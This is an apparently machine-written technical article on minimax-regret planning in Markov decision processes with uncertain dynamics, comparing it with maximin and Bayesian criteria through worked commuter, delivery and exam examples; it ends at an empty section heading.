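# Minimax-Regret Planning Against Adversarially Chosen Environment Dynamics

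## The planning problem and the minimax-regret criterion

Minimax-regret planning is a method for choosing a plan when the planner does not know how the environment will respond. The planner identifies the responses that seem possible, calculates how far each plan could fall short of the best plan for each response, and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Leonard Savage introduced the idea to statisticians in 1951. Since 2009, researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research have used it for problems that require a series of decisions, such as restocking a warehouse or routing a rescue team through a disaster area.

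The planning problem can be pictured as a two-player game. The planner first commits to a policy. An adversary, the environment provider (many papers call it "nature"), then picks the environment's behaviour from a permitted set to make the shortfall as large as possible. The adversary doesn't have to be real, because a policy that limits the shortfall it can cause also limits the shortfall in every environment in the set.

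### States, actions and dynamics

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics and give the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

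Take a commuter who drives to work each morning by the bridge or by the tunnel. The states are "at home", "arrived on time" and "arrived late". Arriving on time earns a reward of 1, arriving late earns nothing, and either way the commuter is then back at home. The bridge gets the commuter there on time with probability *p*, and the tunnel with probability 1 − *p*, since the traffic that clogs one has left the other free. (This is Grand-Clément's own first example with roads painted on.)

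A policy is a rule that gives the planner's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The simplest policies look only at the current state, while others may use the whole history. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t* and the discount factor γ is less than 1. Under the policy "always take the bridge", the first possible reward is one step away and contributes γ*p* in expectation. After two steps the commuter is home again with the same prospects, so the policy's value *V* satisfies *V* = γ*p* + γ²*V*, which gives *V* = γ*p*/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7, the bridge is worth about 3.3 and the tunnel about 1.4. The best policy is easy to find when the commuter knows *p*, and standard algorithms find it for larger MDPs with known dynamics.

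### Not knowing which model is true

At *p* = 0.7, the bridge still makes the commuter late three mornings in ten. This randomness is part of the model, so the expected value already accounts for it, and it evens out over many mornings. But the commuter may not know *p*. If *p* is really 0.4, the bridge is the wrong road every morning, and averaging over mornings doesn't correct the mistake.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe this as a layer of uncertainty on top of the random transitions. Their example is a rescue team that prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area, each with different routes blocked. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a medical example. A model that doctors fit to past records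 describes how the average patient responds to a treatment. An individual patient may respond differently because of unmeasured factors, and there may be too few records to estimate even the average response accurately.

This second layer is modeled as a set of MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in their dynamics (and sometimes in their rewards). The dynamics the provider may choose from form the admissible set, which most papers call the "uncertainty set." Suppose the commuter knows only that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.9. That interval is the admissible set, and it does not indicate which values are more likely.

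### Regret, maximum regret, minimax regret

Under given dynamics, the regret of a policy is the value of the best policy for those dynamics minus the value of the policy used. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it has anywhere in the admissible set. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any allowed policy achieves. With *V*(π, *P*) for the value of policy π under dynamics *P*, and 𝒫 for the admissible set, it is

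$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',P)-V(\pi,P)\Big].$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The benchmark π′ is a policy chosen with knowledge of *P*, which the planner lacks when choosing π. The provider picks the *P* that makes the gap between the two policies largest, and the planner picks the π that makes this largest gap as small as possible. Researchers who use costs instead of rewards, such as Rigter and colleagues, swap the two terms in the bracket.

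For the commuter, "always the bridge" has its largest regret at *p* = 0.4, where the tunnel would have been on time 60% of mornings. That regret is 0.9 × 0.2/0.19, or about 0.95. "Always the tunnel" has its largest regret, about 3.79, at *p* = 0.9, so the bridge has the smaller maximum regret of the two. This maximum also guarantees that, for any *p* in the range, no policy would have beaten the bridge by more than about 0.95. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier stress this kind of guarantee as an advantage of the criterion.

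### Maximin, and averaging over a prior

Most research on planning with uncertain dynamics uses maximin, a rival to minimax regret in which the planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, present the two criteria as games against the environment, which minimizes the planner's value in the maximin game and maximizes the planner's regret in the regret game. Both criteria remain in use, and *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines them as "robust value" and "robust regret".

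The commuter would take the bridge under either criterion. The two criteria lead to different choices in a smaller problem with one decision, two actions and two possible dynamics, A and B.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Worst reward | Regret under A | Regret under B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| go | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A maximin planner waits, because the worst-case payoff is 1 for waiting and 0 for going. That planner gives up a possible 10 to guarantee 1. A planner who minimises maximum regret goes, because the regret from going is at most 1, under A, whereas the regret from waiting is 9 under B.

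The criteria differ here because A is a poor environment whatever the planner does. Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that they are equivalent when the best attainable result is the same in every state of the world. If the best value were always *c*, regret would be *c* minus the policy's value, so the policy with the smallest maximum regret would also have the highest worst-case value. When the best value varies, a maximin planner focuses on the bad environments even where the choice of policy hardly matters in them. Rigter and colleagues give this conservatism as the main reason for using regret, since a maximin policy can do poorly in most of the possible scenarios.

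Savage also objected that maximin can require a statistician to ignore the evidence. Manski confirms that in clinical trials a maximin planner disregards the trial data, whatever they are, whereas in common balanced designs the minimax-regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average outcome. However, Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports Parmigiani's 1992 argument that minimax regret has the same flaw.

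The other alternative is to assign a prior probability to each possible dynamics and maximise the average value. If B has probability *q*, going is worth 10*q* on average and waiting is worth 1, so the averaging planner goes when *q* exceeds one tenth. If there are good grounds for thinking that B has only a one-in-twenty chance, the averaging planner waits, but the regret planner still goes because its rule does not use probabilities. This drawback is most serious when the admissible set contains far-fetched dynamics.

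In return, the planner does not have to defend a prior. Manski observes that Bayesian statisticians have long struggled to say where priors should come from and have not agreed on a default, and that the choice of prior affects the decision. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same trade-off, in which the Bayesian approach can use knowledge from other tasks while the regret approach needs no distribution over models. Averaging also does not cap the planner's regret. When *q* is one twentieth, waiting is better on average but still leaves a possible regret of 9.

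### The ranking depends on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change which action it selects. For example, the table could include a third action, "gamble", that yields 20 under A and −50 under B.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 1 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
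| go | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| gamble | 20 | −50 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A planner who must choose a single action without randomising now waits. The gamble has by far the largest maximum regret, so the planner does not choose it, but adding it reverses the order of the other two actions. The gamble raises the best attainable reward under A from 1 to 20, which adds 19 to the regret of both old actions there. The best reward under B is still 10, so their regrets there are unchanged. The comparison between going and waiting previously depended on B, where going beats waiting by 9, but now depends on A, where waiting beats going by 1.

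Neither of the other criteria behaves this way. The maximin planner waits with or without the gamble. The averaging planner prefers the gamble whenever B's probability is below one quarter, but adding the gamble does not change how it ranks "wait" and "go".

Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the rest. Herman Chernoff raised this violation in 1954 and thought it "very serious". One consequence is that no fixed preference order can describe a regret minimiser. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a player who is indifferent between three actions when a fourth is also available, but strictly prefers one of the three to another once the third is removed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) raises the more practical worry that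 any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore steer the planner. "Wait" could be promoted in this way because it was the best action under A.

Defenders of the criterion do not deny this. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that satisfying such axioms is not in itself a sound test of a decision rule, and that the context of the decision must also be considered. Manski looks at how the violation affects welfare and argues that it never forces the planner into a dominated choice, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. In the example, "wait" and "go" are both defensible actions before and after the gamble appears.

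Adding options does not always cause this damage. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker axiom about alternatives that are never strictly optimal. Under this axiom, if some old option is still among the best in every state, the new options cannot change which of the old options the planner selects, unless the planner drops the old options altogether. An action paying 0.5 under A and 5 under B could therefore do no harm, since it leaves both benchmarks unchanged. The gamble does harm because it is the best action under A.

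Manski's reply seems enough to answer the charge that the criterion throws value away, but it does not solve the steering problem. In an MDP, the menu is the set of policies the benchmark ranges over, so giving a robot one extra manoeuvre can change how the criterion ranks the policies it already had, even if no sane operator would use the new manoeuvre. A planner who adopts minimax regret should have reasons for what is on the menu and should settle it before anyone computes a regret.

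### Origins, and a second meaning of "regret"

The criterion grew out of Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. In *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) credits Wald with originating the minimax theory and explains the motivation for it. Statisticians of Wald's school held that probabilities for the unknown states of the world were meaningless, or at least could not legitimately be used, so they needed a rule that depended only on the expected result of each act in each state. Savage proposed measuring that result by how far it falls short of the best act's result in the same state. Regan and Boutilier remark that he suggested the criterion without endorsing it.

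Minimax regret was first applied to MDPs in 2009. Regan and Boutilier wanted to help people who find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, so their problem has uncertain rewards and known dynamics. Xu and Mannor (2009) coined the term "parametric regret" for the gap between a strategy's performance and the best achievable once the true parameters are known. They proved that computing the minimax-regret strategy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Ahmed and colleagues point out that these early algorithms handled only uncertain rewards. Their own model also lets the transition probabilities vary, as they do when the provider controls the dynamics.

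Reinforcement learning also uses "regret" in another sense. An algorithm faces the same unknown MDP over many episodes and improves with experience. Its regret is the total it loses relative to the optimal policy over those episodes, and theorists study how fast this total grows. For a finite episodic MDP, Murphy gives the best achievable rate as the order of √(*HSAT*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *T* is the total number of steps. At this rate, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the regret, so the average loss per step approaches zero as *T* grows.

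In the planning problem, Rigter and colleagues define regret for a fixed policy over a single episode whose parameters an adversary chooses. Repeating the episode does not reduce it. A commuter who has committed to the bridge when *p* is 0.4 gives up, on average, one punctual arrival every five mornings, and that rate is the same after ten years.

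## Setting the rules: timing, policies and the benchmark for regret

With *u* for the dynamics, 𝒰 for the admissible set, Π for the policies the planner may use, *V*ᵤ^π for the value of policy π and *V*ᵤ^* for the best attainable value, the game between planner and provider is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\big[V_u^{*}-V_u^{\pi}\big].$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in using "sup" instead of "max" over the dynamics, because a largest regret does not always exist. It does not specify whether Π includes randomised or history-dependent policies, or whether the provider can change *u* while the policy runs. The planner may also prefer a benchmark other than *V*ᵤ^*. These choices change the answer, sometimes severalfold.

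### A delivery by three uncertain roads

A driver has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. The direct road is blocked with probability *q*₀, and a blockage there delays the driver by 1.2 hours. The driver can instead go to a junction, without delay, and cross one of two bridges. Bridge 1 is blocked with probability *q*₁ and bridge 2 with probability *q*₂, and a blockage on either delays the driver by 1 hour. The driver knows only that each probability is between 0 and 1, and any combination of values is possible.

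A plan's value is the negative of its expected delay, so its regret is its expected delay minus the smallest of 1.2*q*₀, *q*₁ and *q*₂.

| Plan | Expected delay (hours) | Dynamics with the largest regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct road | 1.2*q*₀ | *q*₀ = 1, *q*₁ = 0 | 1.2 |
| bridge 1 | *q*₁ | *q*₁ = 1, *q*₂ = 0 | 1 |
| bridge 2 | *q*₂ | *q*₂ = 1, *q*₁ = 0 | 1 |

A driver who must pick one route therefore takes a bridge and accepts a maximum regret of 1 hour.

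If there is only the junction and no direct road, always crossing the same bridge still has a maximum regret of 1. Choosing the bridge by a fair coin flip has an expected delay of (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2. Subtracting the smaller of *q*₁ and *q*₂ gives a regret of half the difference between them, which is at most 0.5. The provider can still block one bridge and clear the other, but the driver now takes the clear one half the time. A maximin planner rates the coin flip and a fixed bridge equally, because the delay is an hour either way when both bridges have blockages. In the full problem, too, a suitable mixture of the three routes has a smaller maximum regret than any one of them.

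The coin helps only if the provider has to fix *q*₁ and *q*₂ before it lands. In the formula, the provider sees the policy, including its probabilities, but not the outcome of the flip. A provider who also saw the outcome would block the chosen bridge and clear the other, so the regret would be 1 either way.

Randomising has practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that it leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, which may be hard to justify to practitioners in fields such as healthcare. Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies, mainly so that their algorithm can search a finite space, and they still report very low regret on their benchmarks. At the junction, that restriction would double the maximum regret.

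### When a worst case exists

With discounted rewards, the value of a policy varies continuously with the dynamics. Grand-Clément proves this by stopping the process after *H* steps. The value up to that point is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and the remainder is at most *r*γ^*H*/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as *H* grows. Here *r* is the size of the largest reward. If the admissible set is compact (closed and bounded), it therefore contains dynamics that give the policy its lowest value.

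The same argument applies to regret. When the dynamics are known, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and there are finitely many such policies. *V*ᵤ^* is therefore the pointwise maximum of finitely many continuous functions, so it is also continuous, and the regret attains its supremum on a compact set.

The driver's admissible set is a closed cube, so each regret in the table is a true maximum. If the set left out *q*₁ = 1, the provider could bring the regret of bridge 1 arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1 itself. Discounting or a fixed horizon matters too, because without either, a tiny change in the dynamics can make the value jump. Suppose a ferry leaves with probability ε each minute and a passenger cares only about arriving, however late. The passenger is certain to arrive for every positive ε but never arrives when ε is 0.

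Grand-Clément shows that some policy achieves the best worst-case value even when the admissible set is not compact, as long as the planner may randomise and use the whole history. The same reasoning works for regret, which is why the formula can have "min" over policies but needs "sup" over dynamics.

### Dynamics that stay fixed, and dynamics that change

Suppose that one of the commuter's two roads is always clear and the other always jammed, so that *p* is either 1 or 0, and that the provider fixes *p* once. A commuter who ignores the past can do no better than flip a coin every morning, which is worth about 2.37 when γ is 0.9. A commuter who remembers can flip a coin on the first morning, then keep to that road if it was clear and otherwise switch for good, which is worth about 4.29. The best possible value is about 4.74 whichever road is clear, so memory cuts the maximum regret from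 2.37 to 0.45.

If the provider can choose a new *p* every morning, the commuter can't use yesterday's traffic to predict today's. The commuter therefore goes back to flipping a coin each day, with a maximum regret of 2.37 against a benchmark chosen with knowledge of the provider's choices.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three kinds of changing dynamics. The provider may choose them before seeing the current state, after seeing the state but before the action, or after the action. If the provider chooses after the action, the commuter's worst-case value falls to zero, because the provider can jam whichever road the commuter takes. Whenever the provider chooses after seeing the state, a planner who maximises worst-case value gains nothing from memory and can use a simpler policy. The guarantee is worse, however, because the planner in effect faces a larger, rectangular set, in which the uncertainty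 at one state does not limit the uncertainty at another.

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar trade-off for games on graphs, where the environment picks the next state directly and the value is a long-run average. In one example, the environment must always respond the same way at a given state. The planner visits that state once, sees the response, and then either keeps returning or settles elsewhere for good. One trial visit does not affect a long-run average, so this policy has zero regret, which no policy without memory can achieve.

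Finding such policies is harder, however. If the environment may behave in any way, deciding whether the planner can keep its regret below a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not among the hardest problems in NP. If the environment must respond consistently, the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the environment commits to a fixed sequence of moves, no algorithm solves every case.

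The appropriate rule depends on the application. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a map that is unknown but fixed from an environment that may behave differently on each visit. In its example, a robot can take a long route that is certainly open, or go to see whether a wall blocks a shortcut. The wall does not move, so what the robot learns by looking remains useful. Looking adds 2 units of cost if the wall is there and saves 7 if it is not. A planner that minimises worst-case cost takes the long route, with a maximum regret of 7, while one that minimises maximum regret goes to look, with a maximum regret of 2.

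Rigter and colleagues argue that, for rectangular sets, fixed and changing dynamics are equivalent, so deterministic policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient. Both claims hold for worst-case value but not for regret. Their argument is that fixing the probabilities at one state and action does not restrict the provider's choices elsewhere, so a provider who fixes everything in advance should do as much damage as one who reacts to each action. The junction is a counterexample for regret. Its admissible set is rectangular, but the coin flip has half the maximum regret of either bridge when the provider moves first, and no advantage when the provider reacts. The benchmark links the two bridges, because a blockage on bridge 1 causes regret only if bridge 2 is less likely to have one.

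Lutz and colleagues study an easier case, in which the planner learns *u* just before setting out but has to prepare its policies earlier. The planner prepares *k* policies and uses the best of them once the true model is known. Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because one such policy could identify the true model and then branch, in effect acting as several policies. On all their benchmarks, the largest fall in regret came from adding a second policy, which often brought the regret close to zero. In the delivery problem, however, a firm that has prepared two of the three routes still has a maximum regret of 1, because both may be blocked while the third is clear. It needs all three routes to bring the regret to zero.

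### Swapping the order of moves

If the provider moves first at the junction but can randomise, it can block bridge 1 and clear bridge 2 half the time, and do the reverse the other half. Every policy then has an average regret of 0.5. The planner's coin flip never has a regret above 0.5, so each side can guarantee 0.5 and it doesn't matter who moves first. Without randomisation the order would matter, because the regret would be 1 if the planner committed first and 0 if the planner could see the provider's choice.

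The provider's best mixture is called a least favourable prior, because it is the distribution over dynamics that a planner would least like to face. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that the order of moves can be swapped for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed, finite horizon. A randomised policy is then equivalent to a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies, which may depend on the history. The provider also mixes finitely many MDPs, and the average regret is linear in each mixture, so the problem is a finite zero-sum game and the standard minimax theorem applies. If the provider moves second, it need not randomise, since an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them.

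Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the best policy against the least favourable prior has an average regret equal to the minimax regret, but its maximum regret may be higher, so knowing this prior is not enough to give the planner a minimax-regret policy. At the junction, "always bridge 1" is a best reply to the provider's mixture and has an average regret of 0.5, but its maximum regret is 1. The planner has to mix the best replies so that the provider gains nothing by changing its prior.

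The swap also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark policy knows the prior but not the dynamics that the provider draws from it. Against the half-and-half mixture, this benchmark does no better than a coin flip, so a planner who also knows the prior has no regret, although one who must commit first can still have some. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a gap exists whenever two of the MDPs have no optimal policy in common. They leave open whether the original swap holds for uncountable families of priors, such as Dirichlet distributions over the transition probabilities.

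The experiments compare least favourable priors with the uniform prior that researchers often use by default. In the simplest experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior for each option was roughly a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. This prior changed with the number of options and the discount factor, so no single prior is least favourable in general.

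The group also generated five collections of 16 random MDPs and computed the minimax policy for each. Its worst-case average regret was well below that of the policy tuned to a uniform prior. This mainly confirms that the algorithm works, because a minimax policy has the lowest worst case by definition. A harder test used an infinite set of MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. Here the group adjusted the policy and the prior together by gradient steps. The resulting policy was the most robust of the three compared across six test priors, although this training isn't guaranteed to find the true minimax solution.

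### Measuring regret against an existing policy

The benchmark *V*ᵤ^* measures how far a policy falls short of perfection. A hospital or a company that already has a working policy may care more about not doing worse than it does now. In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, replaced the optimal policy with this existing baseline, π_B, and solved

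$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\big[V_u^{\pi}-V_u^{\pi_B}\big].$$

The baseline scores zero, so the solution scores at least zero. If the admissible set contains the true dynamics, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one.

Both policies face the same *u*, so this test is less cautious than the usual one, which requires the new policy's worst value to beat the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the new policy gains 1 in a well-understood state, then both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either 10 or −10. The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in either case. When the uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail the usual test against itself.

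Suppose the delivery firm currently uses bridge 1. If the driver sometimes goes another way, the provider can clear bridge 1 and block the rest, so the only policy guaranteed not to do worse than the baseline is to keep using bridge 1. That policy has a maximum regret of 1 against the true optimum. The baseline benchmark therefore protects the firm from switching to a worse policy, but does not measure how far its current policy falls short of the optimum. One advantage of this benchmark is that adding a new option cannot change the ranking of the old ones, because each policy's score depends only on that policy and the baseline.

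Petrik and colleagues prove that randomisation can be necessary here too. In one of their examples, no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, but an even mixture of two actions guarantees an improvement of one half. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets. It becomes tractable if the dynamics under the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's value is then a constant and the task reduces to ordinary maximin planning. The solution never falls further short of the true optimum than the baseline does. A second bound on that shortfall depends on the model's errors in the states that the optimal and baseline policies visit, rather than on its largest error anywhere.

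Their practical algorithm treats the model as exact wherever the planner follows the baseline. This is reasonable if the data came from running the baseline, but it gives up the strict guarantee, since the true dynamics may now lie outside the set. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm clearly beat three alternatives when data were scarce. It followed the baseline except where the model was good. Planning as if the estimated model were exact everywhere sometimes did much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most cases on a battery energy-trading problem, though that result averages only five runs.

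### Why a good plan can look wrong halfway

The formula assumes that the planner commits to a policy and carries it out. A planner who recalculates along the way may abandon the policy, even without learning anything new. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) illustrates this with a student who has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be easy or hard. The payoffs below fit that example.

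| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Maximum regret on day 1 | Maximum regret on day 2, remaining plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 | no longer possible |
| play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| play both days | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

On the first day the student plans to play that day and study the next. On the second day she compares only the two plans that are still possible, and she plays again. The benchmark for a hard exam was 10, set by studying on both days. Without that plan the benchmark falls to 4, and skipping study on the second day no longer leads to high regret.

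If she keeps the lost option in the benchmark, the regrets on the second day are still 6 and 7, and she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that a planner who receives no new information and keeps the original menu as the benchmark never has reason to reverse a choice. The driver at the junction must also choose a benchmark. The coin flip has a maximum regret of 0.5 when measured against only the two bridges, but 1 if the direct road stays in the benchmark, because that road may have been clear while both bridges were blocked.

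New information can cause reversals even when the menu stays the same. In another version of the example, the student plans to study on the second day, but learns after the first day whether the exam is hard or easy. Whichever answer she gets, she now prefers to play. Her preference changes because each answer can now have its own worst-case probability distribution, whereas before the news a single distribution had to cover both. Halpern and Leung identify a condition on the planner's beliefs, similar to rectangularity, that prevents such reversals, but they acknowledge that conditions of this kind often fail in practice.

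Maximin planners can have the same problem. In an example from Grand-Clément, a planner starts in one of two states with equal probability. The first is worth 1 − *p*, where *p* is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In the second, the planner chooses between nothing and a bet worth 2*p* − 1. Planning to take the bet with probability one half guarantees an average of one quarter whatever *p* is, because the effects of *p* in the two states cancel out. But a planner who lands in the second state and recalculates finds that the bet could lose 1, and refuses it.

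One response is for the student to plan around her own future reversals. She knows she will not study on the second day, so she removes "play, then study" from her list. Of the two plans left, studying on both days has a maximum regret of 8 and playing on both days has a maximum regret of 7, so she plays on both days. If she could commit to the original plan, her maximum regret would be 6.

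## Describing the admissible dynamics, and why they cannot be listed

So far the driver has known nothing about the roads, so each blockage probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A planner with records, a physical model or a map can usually rule out many combinations of these probabilities. The shape of the remaining set determines how bad the worst case is and how hard it is to find.

### Building the set

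Most constructions start from counts. If an action led to the next state *s*′ on 40 of 100 occasions, the estimated probability of *s*′ is 0.4. An interval set places a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* around each estimate. At state *s* and action *a*, it admits every probability distribution μ over next states that respects the bounds:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{\mu:\ \ell(s,a,s')\le\mu(s')\le u(s,a,s')\ \text{for every } s'\}.$$

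An L1 ball instead limits the total deviation from the estimated distribution p̂:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\Big\{\mu:\ \sum_{s'}\big|\mu(s')-\hat p_{s,a}(s')\big|\le\varepsilon_{s,a}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the delivery firm has records of 100 trips along a coast road. The driver was on time on 40 trips, one hour late on 30, two hours late on 20 and three hours late on 10. The estimated distribution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with a mean delay of 1 hour. Intervals of ±0.1 around each probability admit (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), which has a mean delay of 1.4 hours. An L1 ball of radius 0.2 also lets any single probability move by 0.1, but it excludes this distribution, because four changes of 0.1 add up to 0.4. The worst the provider can do inside the ball is to move 0.1 from "on time" to "three hours late", for a mean delay of 1.3 hours.

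The data determine how wide the intervals should be. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) treats each count as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses and uses a standard confidence interval. For 40 occurrences in 100 trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. An untried action gets the interval from 0 to 1. To make all the intervals hold at once with probability 1 − δ, the planner can divide δ by the number of transitions and use the result as the error probability for each interval. A model with more transitions therefore needs wider intervals, unless it also has more data.

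*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that interval sets and L1 balls are polytopes, meaning that each is defined by finitely many linear inequalities and has finitely many corners. In the coast-road example, the interval set has 6 corners and the ball has 12. The planner can add linear constraints, such as that one bridge is never more likely to close than another. Grand-Clément also lists sets based on Euclidean distance or on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. These sets have curved boundaries and usually infinitely many extreme points.

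Sometimes the whole model depends on a few physical quantities. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that communicates through two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. At each position, a message gets through with probability *v*₁θ₁ + *v*₂θ₂, where the planner knows the coefficients *v*₁ and *v*₂. A richer version in their experiments has about a million transitions but only six unknown parameters. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, build a medical example in which a patient's uncertain future blood pressure and cholesterol affect several rewards and transition probabilities at once.

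Other admissible sets consist of possible maps, as in the examples of the robot with the wall and the rescue team with the blocked routes. Each map fully specifies the dynamics.

### Why the planner cannot write out a list

The admissible dynamics cannot be listed if even one unknown probability can take any value in an interval. Suppose *q*₁ can be any number from 0.1 to 0.3, and someone claims to have listed all its possible values. We can divide the interval into three equal pieces, endpoints included, and keep one that does not contain the first value on the list. We then divide that piece the same way and keep a part that does not contain the second value, and so on. The pieces shrink to a number that is in the original interval but not on the list. The interval is therefore uncountable, and so is any admissible set that contains such a range of dynamics.

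Finite sets can also be too large to list. If each of *n* squares on a map may be open or blocked, there are 2^*n* possible maps. A ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion maps a second would need about forty trillion years. Listing only the corners of a continuous set has the same problem. The driver's cube has 2³ = 8 corners, and *m* independent intervals give 2^*m*. A model with 100 states, two actions in each state and two possible outcomes per action has 200 intervals and about 10⁶⁰ corners.

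In other cases the planner can only test candidate dynamics. The firm might accept a map as possible if it leaves some route to every customer. Checking one map is quick, but doesn't produce a list of those that pass. A simulator provides even less information. It might generate journeys from a given wind speed and tide, so the planner can sample from the dynamics under any conditions it chooses but never sees the transition probabilities.

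### Rectangular and coupled sets

A set is rectangular if the provider can choose the probabilities at each state and action without regard to its choices elsewhere. In symbols, the set is a product of local sets:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The driver's cube has this form, as do interval sets and L1 balls built separately for each state and action. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but allows links between the actions at one state. The commuter's roads are an example, because the bridge is clear with probability *p* and the tunnel with probability 1 − *p*.

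Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, illustrate the difference with three unknown probabilities. *x* and *y* belong to different actions at the same state, and *z* belongs to another state. If each can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is rectangular. If *y* must equal 2*x*, it is only s-rectangular. If *z* must also equal *x*, the states are linked and the set is coupled. Grand-Clément's general test for s-rectangularity is whether combining any two members of the set, with the probabilities of one at some states and of the other at the rest, always produces a member of the set.

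Coupling is common in practice. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a single distance budget for the whole model, where a large deviation at one state leaves less of the budget for the others. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that joint confidence regions and shared hidden factors also lead to coupled sets.

A planner who ignores the coupling prepares for combinations that cannot happen. Suppose a delivery route crosses bridge 1 and then bridge 2, and a closure on either costs an hour. A west wind, which blows with probability θ, closes bridge 1. Otherwise an east wind closes bridge 2. The closure probabilities are then *q*₁ = θ and *q*₂ = 1 − θ, and the expected delay is exactly 1 hour for every θ. The firm has not noticed the role of the wind, and its records give an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for each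 bridge. (The numbers come from a counterexample by Schnitzer and colleagues.)

| Admissible set | What the provider may choose | Worst expected delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| separate intervals | *q*₁ and *q*₂ independently, from 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.4 |
| narrowed intervals | *q*₁ and *q*₂ independently, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 |
| wind model | θ from 0.4 to 0.6, which fixes both | 1 |

The wind model narrows the intervals because *q*₂ cannot be below 0.4 unless θ is above 0.6. Even the narrowed intervals admit *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 0.6, which no wind can produce. If a road round the bay always adds 1.1 hours, a maximin planner who uses either rectangular set will take that road, although the bridges are faster on average whatever the wind. The separate intervals also overstate the bridge route's maximum regret against the bay road, giving 0.3 hours when the true value is zero.

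### Learning the shared parameters

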